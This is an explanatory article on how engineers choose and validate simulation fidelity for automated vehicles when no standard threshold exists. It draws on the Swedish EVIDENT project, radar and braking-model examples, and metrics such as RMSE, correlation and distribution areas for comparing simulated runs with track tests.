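# Choosing simulation fidelity for automated vehicles when no standard threshold exists

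## Testing automated vehicles in simulation and on the track

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving, at least under stated conditions. Robotaxis, driverless trucks and self-parking cars all depend on one. Before putting such a vehicle on public roads, a developer has to show that it drives safely enough. Much of the evidence comes from simulation, which the developer then checks against physical tests. Engineers have no generally accepted threshold for how closely the two must agree, so each team decides how detailed its models should be and when they are good enough.

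*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the driving task as including steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing the destination. Some of these functions work within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and others take seconds, such as deciding to overtake. The operational design domain of an automated driving system (ADS) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as one city district in daylight without snow.

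*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in an automated driving system. Sensors such as cameras and radar collect signals, and perception software identifies objects and road structures in them. Localization estimates where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration commands. Some designs replace part or all of this chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to commands, so testers have fewer intermediate results to inspect.

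Engineers check automated vehicles through verification and validation (V and V). Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, for example whether it issues the brake command within the specified time. Validation means checking whether it does what its intended use requires, including in situations the designers overlooked.

Road driving can't be the only way to validate an ADS, because it would take too many kilometres. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 150 million kilometres. If an ADS were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering *n* kilometres without a fatal crash would be about e^(−*n*/150 million), which drops below 5% only once *n* passes about 450 million. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 450 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that it is no more dangerous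 than human drivers. Any fatal crash would increase the distance required. Lambertenghi and colleagues also put the figure at hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that a software change can require fresh evidence. Road driving also exposes other road users to the failures the testers are looking for.

Testing on a closed track avoids endangering pedestrians because a dummy can take their place. But track time is scarce, and each run takes effort to set up. Simulation makes rare and dangerous situations easier to repeat, and many simulations can run in parallel. Regulators accept simulation with conditions. UN regulations of June 2026 require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reported.

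Everything in a simulation is a model, so a simulated result can differ from its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this difference, called the reality gap, can make a test's pass or fail result wrong. A simulated world that is easier to drive in than the real one hides failures and produces false confidence, while faults in the simulation itself produce false alarms, which lead engineers to spend time on failures that never occur on the road. False confidence is more dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to recheck a passing result.

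### One pedestrian crossing, twice

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a standard test in which a pedestrian walks out from behind parked cars into the path of an approaching vehicle. *Digital Twin-Based Simulated Automotive Radar for Virtual Testing* (Karadag, 2024), a master's thesis, compares runs of this test at AstaZero, a proving ground in Sweden, with a reconstruction in CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. It covers four cases, with an adult or a child dummy and the car at 15 or 30 km/h.

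On the track, a human drove a car with two radars in its front bumper. A robot used a rope to pull the dummy across the road. Positioning equipment on the car and the dummy recorded where each really was, which gave a reference for everything else.

To run the same scenario (the road, the conditions, the road users and how they all behave over time) in a simulator, somebody has to model each piece of it:

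- **The road and surroundings.** AstaZero supplied a precise digital map of the track with its lanes, markings and slopes. The map did not bring the barriers, the trees or a nearby warehouse into the simulator, so Karadag added them separately. They matter because barriers reflect radar strongly.
- **The actors.** These were the dummy, 181 cm tall for the adult and 114 cm for the child, and two parked cars. The simulated dummy followed the recorded path exactly.
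- **The sensors.** Karadag tried two radar models. CarMaker's "High Fidelity" radar outputs a list of objects directly. The other model traces rays as they bounce around the scene and returns raw detection points, as a physical radar does. Despite the names, the ray-tracing model is the more detailed one.
- **The vehicle dynamics.** CarMaker had no model of the actual test car, so Karadag picked one from the available set and adjusted its parameters.
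- **The control computer.** In a full test of an ADS, the driving software and the computer it runs on would decide when to brake, and the simulation would have to reproduce their timing too. Here it did not have to. A person drove on the track, and the simulated car followed the recorded speed.

The study tests models of a radar and a car. No ADS made any decisions in the simulation, which limits what we can learn from the study, but it is still quite instructive.

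All four cases used the same map, simulator and car model, but the error in the simulated car's position along the road varied widely. It averaged 0.18 m with the adult dummy at 15 km/h, and 0.36 m and 0.40 m in the two middle cases. With the child dummy at 30 km/h it was 3.86 m, mainly because the simulated car accelerated too late. A car at that speed travels 3.86 m in nearly half a second, and in a braking test an error that large could easily change whether the car hits the dummy.

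The misplaced car then made the radar results less accurate. In that fourth case, both radar models put the pedestrian about 3.6 m off along the road, compared with 0.50 m and 0.39 m in the first case. Karadag attributes the gap in the sensor results to the vehicle model, though someone who looked only at the radar output might well have blamed the radar.

The choice of radar model did matter in other ways. The less detailed model missed the pedestrian behind the parked cars, while the ray-tracing model detected the pedestrian at close to the right moment. But extra detail did not always improve accuracy. When Karadag used about 25 times as many rays, the simulation took 358 seconds instead of 35, and the tracking error rose slightly.

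### What is real and what is simulated

Many tests mix elements of pure simulation and track testing. Engineers name them after the part they put "in the loop", the cycle in which the system senses, acts, and senses the result of its action.

| Method | Driving software | Computer | Vehicle | Road and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | a model of it | simulated or absent | simulated | simulated |
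| Software-in-the-loop | real | ordinary development computer | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | usually real | real | simulated, or real in part | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | real | real | real | partly or wholly simulated |
| Track test | real | real | real | real road, often with dummies |

Software-in-the-loop testing is the main method because it needs no special equipment and can run at scale. Volvo Cars has a toolchain for it, a set of models and software that together produce a simulated test. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, checked this toolchain by driving representative scenarios on a test track and then fine-tuning the simulated scenarios to match the track runs.

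*Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) describes vehicle-in-the-loop testing of a stock Toyota RAV4 on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn and steer while the car stays in place. The experimenters had switched off the radar functions, so Openpilot, a driver-assistance program, controlled the car using only simulated images. Engineers at the Swedish research institute RISE simulate more inputs, feeding a real vehicle artificial speed, satellite position, camera and radar signals, according to RISE's *Virtualised vehicle tests in a controlled environment*.

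These labels are imprecise. The Toyota was a real vehicle with real brakes, but its position in the simulated world came partly from a simple mathematical model of how a car turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe a test instead by whether each of six components is real or simulated: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle motion), and the control computer with its software. A set-up with a real component in the loop also still needs checking. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues point out in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that engineers typically have to compare in-the-loop tests back-to-back with proving-ground tests, which have their own uncertainties.

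Whether a test is open-loop or closed-loop matters at least as much as which parts are real. In an open-loop test, the software processes a fixed recording. It may detect a pedestrian and command the car to brake, but the command can't change the recorded images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the car slows, the pedestrian appears at a different distance in the next image, and the software must respond to that new image. Small errors can therefore build up or cancel out. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the two kinds of test gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

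### The EVIDENT project

The Swedish research project EVIDENT set out to measure the gap between virtual and physical tests across several companies' toolchains. It ran from April 2022 to December 2024 with a grant of 8.9 million kronor, according to *Enabling Virtual Validation and Verification for ADAS and AD Features* (2025), a project page from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency.

SAFER's *EVIDENT Final event* (2024) lists nine project partners. AstaZero coordinated the project and ran the physical tests. The industrial partners were Aptiv, which supplies vehicle components, the driverless-truck company Einride, the car maker Zeekr, and Asymptotic AI, which processes and annotates vehicle data. The research partners were the transport research institute VTI, RISE, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. Five of the nine each brought its own virtual toolchain.

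The project's test vehicle was a Volvo XC90 with open-source software that recorded sensor data and could control the brake, throttle and steering. The pedestrian crossing above was also part of EVIDENT but used Aptiv's car. The partners first agreed on how to analyse the gap, then held a series of workshops on key performance indicators (KPIs), the measurements used to judge a simulation. Finally, they divided five use cases among themselves, ran them physically and virtually, and compared the results.

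The partners had planned broader simulations but cut the scope to five cases. The problems Vinnova lists are a broken radar, a fully booked test track and staff leaving the partner companies.

At the end the partners held a four-hour workshop on what had been difficult, and followed it with a survey. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, report the outcome: 17 challenges, each with the experts' proposed remedies and the obstacles to them. Only six of the 17 are technical. Many of the rest are familiar from any joint project, such as scarce track time, staff turnover and suppliers who keep their sensor models secret. Three of them go to the heart of how much fidelity to aim for, where fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces selected properties of the real thing. (Whether that accuracy is enough for a given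 use is a separate question, that of validity.)

The experts found it hard to model all the interacting parts of a whole vehicle and to know how far to trust the result. A test-site operator said it was hard to "know when it is good enough, as there is no standard way". A respondent from a research institute thought the problem was mild at the lower levels of testing, where a manufacturer and its suppliers can settle it internally and later tests will catch what they miss. At the higher levels, they have to convince outside assessors.

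The experts mainly proposed agreeing on KPIs and acceptance criteria (the rules for deciding whether a simulation may be used) before testing, and using different levels of fidelity for different tests. One expert also wanted to reduce complexity by setting limits for the component models. Yet the experts classed the challenge as unsolved. Too many models need validating before anyone can assess the whole, each model's effect on the overall result is hard to work out, and few people have access to or knowledge of the full vehicle system.

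**Fidelity needs change during a project.** Car makers commonly plan development as a V, with design moving down from whole-vehicle requirements to individual components and testing moving back up from components to the whole vehicle. A unit test near the bottom can use a crude model, but the tests at the top need a much better one. One respondent warned against expecting the best agreement between simulation and track early in a project.

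The remedy is to write down, for each phase, what fidelity its tests require and why. This is difficult because requirements keep changing, the physical vehicle and its digital counterpart may be at different stages of development, and people can misunderstand each other about scope, as the EVIDENT partners did. There also seems to be no ready-made table to copy from. One respondent asked for a new research project to work out which fidelity each stage of the V-model needs.

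**Meaningful metrics.** Before the partners can call a gap acceptable, they must agree on what to measure and what counts as a good result. Nine of the ten survey respondents had encountered this problem, in EVIDENT or elsewhere. They suggested breaking the system into components and relating each sensor's output to properties of the objects it detects, and one wanted fidelity limits for particular tests. Poor documentation made this harder, as did standards that the experts found too abstract. One respondent noted that the UN guidelines do not specify how to derive metrics and thresholds for a specific use.

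The experts' advice to break the system down is in tension with what they said about full-system behaviour. Splitting a vehicle into components makes each limit easier to set, but it creates more models to validate and does not show how an error in one affects the whole system. Karadag's fourth case is a small example, since no limit on the radar model alone would have caught a car in the wrong place.

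Seven people took part in the study's workshop and ten answered its survey, all from one project. Three of the ten worked for test-site operators and none for a regulator. The respondents judged from memory whether they had met a problem elsewhere, and Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad work at institutions that were partners in the project. The study is good evidence that experienced practitioners, with time and a shared test vehicle, still lacked an agreed way to decide when a simulation is good enough, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is across the industry. It also proposes remedies but did not test them.

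The project's own summary is also more positive than its closing study. On Vinnova's page, the project members wrote that EVIDENT provided a method for gap analysis and credibility assessment, where credibility means how far the evidence justifies relying on a simulation for a given decision. The survey respondents complained that established methods for this were missing. Both can be true, since a method that one project has tried is not yet established.

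Outside the project, Beiker (2019) had already listed how to quantify model fidelity as one of three unsettled issues in *Unsettled Issues in Determining Appropriate Modeling Fidelity for Automated Driving Systems Simulation*, a report for the engineering society SAE. Another was what to require of sensor, vehicle, environment and driver models, which is close to what the Swedish experts were still asking for six years later. SAFER reports that a successor project began in June 2026 with AstaZero, Aptiv, Volvo, the simulator company IPG and Mid Sweden University. According to Vinnova's *EVIDENT 2* (2026), the project is due to develop credibility metrics and ways to validate sub-models by June 2028.

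## Fidelity, realism, validity and credibility

Engineers can mean at least four things when they call a simulator good, and a simulator can have some of them without the rest. The vocabulary is unsettled. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that researchers in software engineering, robotics, computer vision and vehicle engineering use terms such as fidelity, realism and validity in overlapping or inconsistent ways. Three of the four terms have come up already, and realism is new:

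- **Fidelity** is accuracy in selected properties. A model has no fidelity in general, only fidelity in stopping distance, in radar reflections and so on.
- **Realism** is a looser notion: how far a simulation resembles real observations, scenarios or behaviour. A simulated street can look entirely real without matching any actual street.
- **Validity** is whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use. Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, hold that no model is absolutely valid, only "sufficiently valid" for some application.
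- **Credibility** is how far the evidence justifies relying on a simulation for a stated decision.

Some engineers define credibility by its effect on people. In its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) defines it as "the quality to elicit belief or trust" in the results. Braun and colleagues adopt that wording and conclude that nobody can produce credibility objectively. The definition above is stricter, because people can trust a polished demonstration more than they should.

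### Three hard cases

Suppose a simulator produces camera images that look exactly like photographs, but the simulated car's brakes are too strong. The car is travelling at 50 km/h when it brakes for a pedestrian 13 m ahead. In the simulator, it decelerates at 9 m/s² and stops after 10.7 m. The real car decelerates at only 6 m/s², needs 16.1 m to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. The simulator is realistic, and its images have high fidelity, but it isn't valid for this test. It might still be valid for checking whether the perception software finds pedestrians in a fixed set of images, since braking doesn't affect those images.

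A robotics experiment shows the same split. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a robot that moves an ultrasound probe over a dummy body, using a controller trained only in simulation. Neither the realism of single images nor the controller's success in simulation was enough to predict how well it would work on the real robot. It also mattered whether the simulated image changed as the real one would when the probe moved. The mathematical analysis suggests this is because a constant error mostly leaves the robot slightly off target, while an error that varies with the robot's motion makes the control loop less stable. If that carries over to cars, a wrong brake model is the worse kind of error, because it changes how each image follows from the car's last action.

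The second simulator has hardly any graphics, but at every step it gives the planning software a perfect list of the objects around the car. Schütt, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy for Quality in Simulation-based Development and Testing*, use an example of software it would suit, a collision-avoidance function for urban intersections that takes in an object list and outputs a path with speeds. Such software never receives an image, so photorealism can't affect what it does. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, agree that simple graphics may suffice for testing strategic planning if the traffic model is good. Perception tests need far more detailed surroundings, with the right physical properties.

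This simulator is adequate only for testing what the planner does with correct information, whereas real perception sometimes misses objects or puts them in the wrong place. The simulated car also has to move realistically. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran FrenetiX, a motion planner, through highway lane changes in a plain two-dimensional simulator and again in one with detailed vehicle physics. A run failed if the car came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended more than two metres from its goal. The two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result in only 62.3% of scenarios. The experiment included no real car, so we can't tell which simulator was right, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that a plain simulator will do just because the software under test is a planner.

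In the third case, a braking model is accurate to within a few centimetres, but its makers have left and kept no record of their test runs, their sources for the parameters or the software version. The model may well be valid for the job, but nobody else has good reason to believe so. NASA guards against this by requiring records of a model's intended use, acceptance criteria and known defects. Freyer and Düser explain that such records matter more than they used to because different specialists now build the sub-models, join them and run them, and each knows only a part. Previously, one engineer did all of this and interpreted the results, and knew from experience where the model could be trusted. Records cannot correct a model with the wrong brakes, but a new team can replace lost evidence by testing the model again.

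A thorough, honest record can also support a wrong model, for instance if a miscalibrated speed sensor distorted every track run. And an inaccurate model can be valid. Parker (2020) notes in *Model Evaluation* that modellers sometimes misrepresent a thing on purpose because it serves their aim. For example, a team might make the simulated brakes weaker than the real ones. If the simulated car still stops short of the pedestrian, the real car should too. The model is valid for showing that the car can stop in time, but not for estimating how often another car would hit it from behind.

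### The validity domain

Braun and colleagues define a model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions under which the model is sufficiently valid. For a braking model, these conditions would include speed, load and road surface.

Suppose a team validates its braking model on a dry track. A model with constant tyre grip could pass, and so could one in which grip falls as the water on the road gets deeper. The two make identical predictions when there is no water, so dry runs alone cannot show which is right. On a wet road, where the grip coefficient might fall from 0.8 to 0.5, the first model still predicts that the car stops from 50 km/h in 12.3 m, while the second predicts 19.7 m. To choose between them, the team needs other evidence, such as wet-road measurements of the same tyre or a well-tested theory of how water reduces grip. Rain also changes what cameras and radars receive,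 so the sensor models need their own wet-weather evidence.

Software may let users run a model outside its domain. NASA distinguishes the region where a model's results have compared well with a reference from the wider limits within which it still produces results. Users who run the model outside that region but within the wider limits are extrapolating.

A model's validity domain can also have an irregular shape, since tests at high speed on straight roads and at low speed in bends don't cover high speed in bends. A run can start inside the domain and leave it, for example when the car begins to skid. Braun and colleagues propose monitors that flag when this happens, as part of a scheme for selecting models automatically. Validity depends on the use, so a more demanding use shrinks the same model's domain.

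### Locating the fault

A validity domain describes one model, while a toolchain joins many. Schütt and colleagues therefore sort quality by what an engineer is judging and at what scale:

| Level | Simulation | System under test | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoscopic | a single model, such as the pedestrian | one moment, such as the current distance to the pedestrian | part of a scenario |
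| Microscopic | the connections between models, such as their synchronization | a stretch of time, such as the gap between car and pedestrian passing the same spot | one scenario |
| Macroscopic | the connected models as a whole | many stretches of time, such as the overall probability of collision | a set of scenarios |

They assume that nobody can ever make a general statement about the quality of a simulation, and their demonstration suggests why. They ran one intersection scenario ten times in each of three set-ups, which combined two simulators with two driving functions. For each run, they added up how far the path deviated from the path in the first run, and they set a limit of 10 m on the total. In the simulator CARLA, one driving function had a total deviation of about 1 m. The other once left its course and drove in a circle, which brought its total to more than 5,000 m, but it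 stayed under the limit in the simulator CarMaker.

An engineer who saw only the 5,000 m figure could not tell whether the fault was in the driving function, its connection to the simulator or the simulator's physics. The test also measures only repeatability, and a simulator that models braking incorrectly could produce the same wrong result every time.

### Should a team always choose the highest fidelity?

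There is a simple argument for always choosing the most detailed models available:

1. More detail brings a model closer to reality.
2. A closer model gives more reliable verdicts.
3. Cost is the only drawback.

Parker describes the ideal behind this kind of thinking, a perfect and complete representation of the target, and argues for judging models by how well they suit their purpose instead. The argument for adding detail holds for a perfect copy of the car and the road, which would give correct verdicts. But no team can build one, so the argument's premises have to hold for each added piece of detail, and they often don't.

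A more detailed model can be less accurate than a simple one, because the extra detail adds parameters whose values modellers may get wrong. Suppose a real car's brakes take 0.2 seconds to act and then slow it at 6 m/s². It stops in 18.9 m from 50 km/h and in 69.9 m from 100 km/h, but a team has only the 50 km/h measurement. The team tunes a simple model with no brake delay to match that measurement, and the model predicts 75.4 m from 100 km/h, which is 5.6 m too long. The team also builds a more detailed model that includes the delay, but it can't measure the delay and guesses 0.5 seconds. Tuning this model gives a deceleration of 8.1 m/s², which also matches the 50 km/h test exactly. From 100 km/h, however, it predicts 61.5 m, which is 8.3 m too short. This error is larger than the simple model's, and it is dangerous because it makes the car appear to stop sooner than it does.

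With the right delay, the detailed model would have been exact, so the extra detail is worth having if the team can measure the inputs that detail requires. The title of a 2022 paper by Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, indicates that the problem isn't limited to cars. Effective dimensions are, roughly, the inputs that influence the result.

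Making a model more realistic can make its predictions worse. Suppose the team now measures the deceleration and corrects it to 6 m/s², but keeps the guessed delay. The model has one wrong parameter instead of two, yet its predicted stopping distance from 50 km/h rises from the correct 18.9 m to 23.0 m, because the two errors had been cancelling out.

Other improvements make no difference to the decision. More realistic trees, for example, don't help a planner that receives an object list. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports on a robot boat that collects floating waste. Better modelling of how the boat responds to commands made its controller more robust than refining the sensor noise did. That ranking may not hold for other machines, but isolating the sources of error and testing which ones the controller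 is sensitive to should work for them too.

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of automated driving. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measure among sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those measures don't establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

Still, there is evidence that detail can matter a great deal. Sorokin and colleagues also tested Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, in emergency braking and in cut-ins, where another car moves into its lane. The plain simulator supplied the true positions of obstacles and used a simple vehicle model, while the detailed one simulated a laser scanner and more of the physics. The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases, mostly passes. When the verdicts differed, the plain simulator usually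 reported a pass and the detailed one a failure. For cut-ins, six searches in the plain simulator found no failures that the detailed one confirmed, while searches in the detailed simulator found 129 on average. Because the detailed simulator served as the reference, these results show that detail changes verdicts in critical situations, but they don't establish that the more detailed verdicts are correct.

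A slow model can make some tests invalid and reduce the number of others that engineers can run. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's real computer normally runs in real time and can't be slowed to match the simulator. If each image arrives 0.2 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h has travelled 2.8 m before its computer receives it, and the test may then fail because of a delay that the real car doesn't have. In a purely software test, engineers can often slow the simulated clock instead, so they only complete fewer tests in the same time. In six hours, Sorokin and colleagues ran about 70 lane-change tests in the detailed simulator and 273 in the plain one.

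Detail can do another kind of harm when developers use a simulator for training. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to guide a four-legged robot through a building. The simple simulation moved the robot directly to its next position, while the detailed one calculated the forces in its legs. In 15 trials on a real robot, controllers from the simple simulation always reached the goal. Those trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% or about 67% of trials, depending on the simulator. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed simulation running slowly, which left less practice, and to controllers adapting to errors in the simulated physics.

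Testing differs from training, though developers who keep tuning software against one simulator may run into the second problem. The robot also had a built-in controller for its legs, and Truong and colleagues say that detailed simulation remains essential for tasks such as handling objects with fingers.

### What if the missing detail matters?

A defender of maximum fidelity can reply that engineers who leave out a detail as irrelevant assume they already know what matters, when tests are run partly to find that out. The omitted detail may matter in ways nobody foresaw.

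In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units that measured the rocket's motion had shut down because a value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for their software. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity only a fifth as fast. Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, but they used simulated output in place of the real units. They could have caught the fault if they had included the units.

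But the engineers had left the units out partly for accuracy. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software, and the simulation updated every 6 milliseconds, while the units ran on a 1-millisecond cycle. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it clearly better to test the real units and lose some accuracy. An engineer told to choose "the highest fidelity" could have defended either choice.

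Even the most detailed simulator contains only the effects that somebody thought to model. The risk of missing effects is therefore a good reason to doubt simplifications, but a weak one for always choosing maximum detail. NASA treats every simplification as carrying an assumption that it won't significantly affect the intended use. A team can check that assumption by repeating a sample of tests with more detail or, better, with real parts, which may behave in ways that nobody modeled.

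### Asking a question that has an answer

A team can decide how detailed a simulator should be only after specifying which property matters, for which system and scenarios, and to support which decision. For example, it could ask how accurately the simulation must reproduce the stopping distance of a particular car braking for pedestrians at up to 50 km/h on dry asphalt, so that the team can decide whether the software is ready for the test track.

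NASA asks for much the same in its record of intended use, which covers the aspects of the real system that the model represents, the intended domain of validation, the expected results and the decisions they will inform. Parker would add who is using the model and how, because a model that works for its builders may mislead other users. A braking model that is good enough for deciding whether to book a test track may not be good enough for deciding whether to release the car on public roads.

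## Measuring the difference between a simulated and a physical test

Once a team knows which property matters and for which decision, it can run the same scenario on a track and in a simulator and measure how far the results differ. Calculating the difference is easy, but it is harder to make sure that both runs were the same test and to know how much the track result would vary if the team repeated the drive.

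### Running the same test twice

Fei and colleagues set out every step of such a comparison in their study of Volvo's software-in-the-loop toolchain. The toolchain runs the planning and control software of an ADS in simulated traffic, and they wanted to know whether the simulated car reacts to other vehicles as the real one does. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. **Design the scenarios.** They report on three. In the first, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. In the second, it is driving at 30 km/h when a slower vehicle cuts in ahead and brakes. In the third, it follows another vehicle through a bend at 55 km/h until that vehicle changes lane and exposes a stationary one.
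2. **Drive them on the track.** The real car ran the same version of the driving software as the simulation, and a soft dummy car on a motorized platform stood in for the other vehicle. They drove each scenario five times.
3. **Record what actually happened.** One log stored signals from the driving software and another stored the precise positions of both vehicles. The original plan can't replace these records, because a dummy car doesn't always follow its path exactly and a person had to start each scenario by hand.
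4. **Replay it in the simulator.** They adjusted the simulated car's initial speed and the other vehicle's path to match the records.
5. **Align the clocks.** They chose a distance to the other vehicle at which the car had not yet reacted, and lined up all the runs at the moment they reached it.
6. **Compare, then repeat.** They compared the gap between the vehicles, the car's speed and its acceleration over time, separately for each successful run.

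What to replay depends on what is being tested. Karadag made the simulated car follow its recorded speed, which suits a test of a radar model. Fei and colleagues replayed only the other vehicle's motion and let the simulated car react, because they were testing its reactions.

Aligning the clocks is a small step, but getting it wrong can ruin the comparison. If one log runs 0.2 seconds behind the other and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, the car seems to be 3 m out of place. An engineer could easily mistake this for an error in the vehicle model.

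Alignment can also hide a real error. If the simulated car detects an obstacle 0.2 seconds too late and the team aligns the runs at the moment of detection, the results won't show the delay. Fei and colleagues deliberately removed a similar difference. Their simulated sensors were idealized, so they tuned the sensors' range until the simulated car first detected the target at about the same distance as the real one. That is reasonable in a study of what the car does after detection, but the results provide no evidence about when the simulated car would detect something.

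### Putting a number on the difference

Suppose the logs contain *n* moments, with track values m₁ to mₙ and simulated values g₁ to gₙ. The most common measure of the difference is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (mᵢ − gᵢ)² ]

Root mean square error (RMSE) has the same unit as the signal, so an error in distance is in metres. But squaring the errors removes their sign, so RMSE doesn't show whether the simulated car stops too early or too late. It also averages over the whole run. A simulation that is 0.3 m off at each of 100 moments has an RMSE of 0.3 m, and so does one that is perfect at 99 moments and 3 m off at the last. If the last moment is when the car comes closest to a pedestrian, the second simulation is much worse.

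Engineers often divide the RMSE by the root mean square of the track signal to get a percentage. These percentages are hard to compare across signals. An error of 1 m/s at a speed of 20 m/s is 5%, while an error of 0.6 m/s² in braking at 3 m/s² is 20%, but the error with the larger percentage is not necessarily the more important one. The percentage also depends on where the recording starts, and adding a few seconds in which the vehicles are far apart and nothing happens will usually make it smaller.

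The second measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which shows how closely two signals follow a straight-line relationship:

r = Σ (mᵢ − m̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / √[ Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² · Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)² ]

Here m̄ and ḡ are the averages of the two signals. Because the formula subtracts them, a constant offset has no effect. If the real gap shrinks from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2 m while the simulated gap shrinks from 15 to 13, 11, 9 and 7 m, the correlation is 1, even though the simulated car always has 5 m more room. Scale has no effect either, so a simulated car that always brakes half as hard as the real one also gives a correlation of 1.

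Two signals with different shapes can correlate strongly if both mostly fall. Suppose a real car approaches an obstacle at a steady 10 m/s, so that the gap is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 m at one-second intervals. A simulated car starts faster but brakes all the way, with gaps of 40, 22.5, 10, 2.5 and 0 m. The correlation between the two sets of gaps is 0.96, even though the real car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s and the simulated one stops just as it touches it.

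So it isn't surprising that most of the correlations in Fei and colleagues' results are above 0.9. They also checked that the correlations differ significantly from zero, but hardly anybody would expect a working simulator to be unrelated to the track. The relative errors are more informative:

| Scenario | Gap to the other vehicle | Speed | Acceleration along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 4.9–17.1% | 3.9–5.3% | 15.5–18.9% |
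| Cut-in | 12.9–16.6% | 1.9–2.7% | 20.7–23.4% |
| Lead vehicle leaves the lane | 8.1–44.3% | 3.6–9.1% | 21.3–36.9% |

In the worst run, the correlation for speed was still 0.99 and the speed error was 9.1%, but the error in the gap was 44.3%. The gap error can be much larger than the speed error partly because errors in speed add up over time. A simulated car that is 0.5 m/s too fast for six seconds ends up 3 m too far forward.

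Fei and colleagues also compared the simulation with an average of the track runs, which makes the simulation look more accurate. In the third scenario, the error in the gap averages 22.4% across the four separate runs, but is only 14.1% against the averaged run, which no real car drove. The second figure is lower because deviations in opposite directions cancel out when the runs are averaged.

Both measures compare signals moment by moment. To compare the outcomes of many runs, such as the smallest gap in each, engineers can use cumulative distributions. Let F(x) be the share of track runs in which the smallest gap was at most x, and G(x) the same share for simulated runs. The area between the two curves is:

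d = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

Suppose three track runs have smallest gaps of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 m, and three simulated runs have 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5 m. Both averages are 2.4 m, so comparing them shows no difference. But from 2.0 to 2.3 m, the track curve F is one third and the simulation curve G is zero, which gives an area of 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1 m. From 2.5 to 2.8 m, F is two thirds and G is one, which gives another 0.1 m. The curves coincide everywhere else, so the total area is 0.2 m. The simulated runs vary too little, which matters because the closest passes are the dangerous ones.

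A weakness of the area metric is that it ignores which replay belongs to which track run. If the replays of those three track runs produced gaps of 2.8, 2.4 and 2.0 m, in that order, the two distributions would be identical and the area would be zero, even though two of the three replays would be wrong by 0.8 m.

### The track result is uncertain too

A difference between the simulated and track results may come from the track test as well as the simulator. In Fei and colleagues' third scenario, two of the four usable runs had gone poorly on the track, and these two had the largest errors.

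Three runs are too few to predict the next one with much precision. The gaps of 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8 m have a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If such gaps are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 1.4 to 3.4 m. With five runs and the same spread, the interval would still extend half a metre either side of the measured average. The area of 0.2 m in the example could also be due to chance. If the same car made two sets of three runs on the same track, with that standard deviation, the expected difference between the two averages would be about 0.26 m, and the area can't be smaller than the actual difference between them.

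The measuring instruments also add errors. In the Darmstadt dissertation *Enhancing Radar Model Validation Methodology for Virtual Validation of Automated Driving Functions*, Elster (2025) checked a high-precision satellite positioning system by driving a car through light barriers at known positions and over lines of foam on the road. At low speeds, the measured position was up to 3.8 cm off along the road and 4.5 cm across it, though inaccuracies in the set-up probably caused some of this error. Satellite signals are easy to receive on an open airfield, but where buildings or trees block them, a positioning unit has to rely on its motion sensors, whose small errors build up over time. A drift of 0.05 m/s puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds.

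Replaying the records introduces further errors. Elster coupled two cars with a tow bar of known length, recorded both cars' positions and fed the recordings into two commercial simulators. The bar's length should have stayed constant in the replay. In one simulator it did, to within the positioning system's specified accuracy, but in the other the error was sometimes larger because the software has to fill in the movement between recorded points. A team could mistake this replay error for an error in its vehicle or sensor model.

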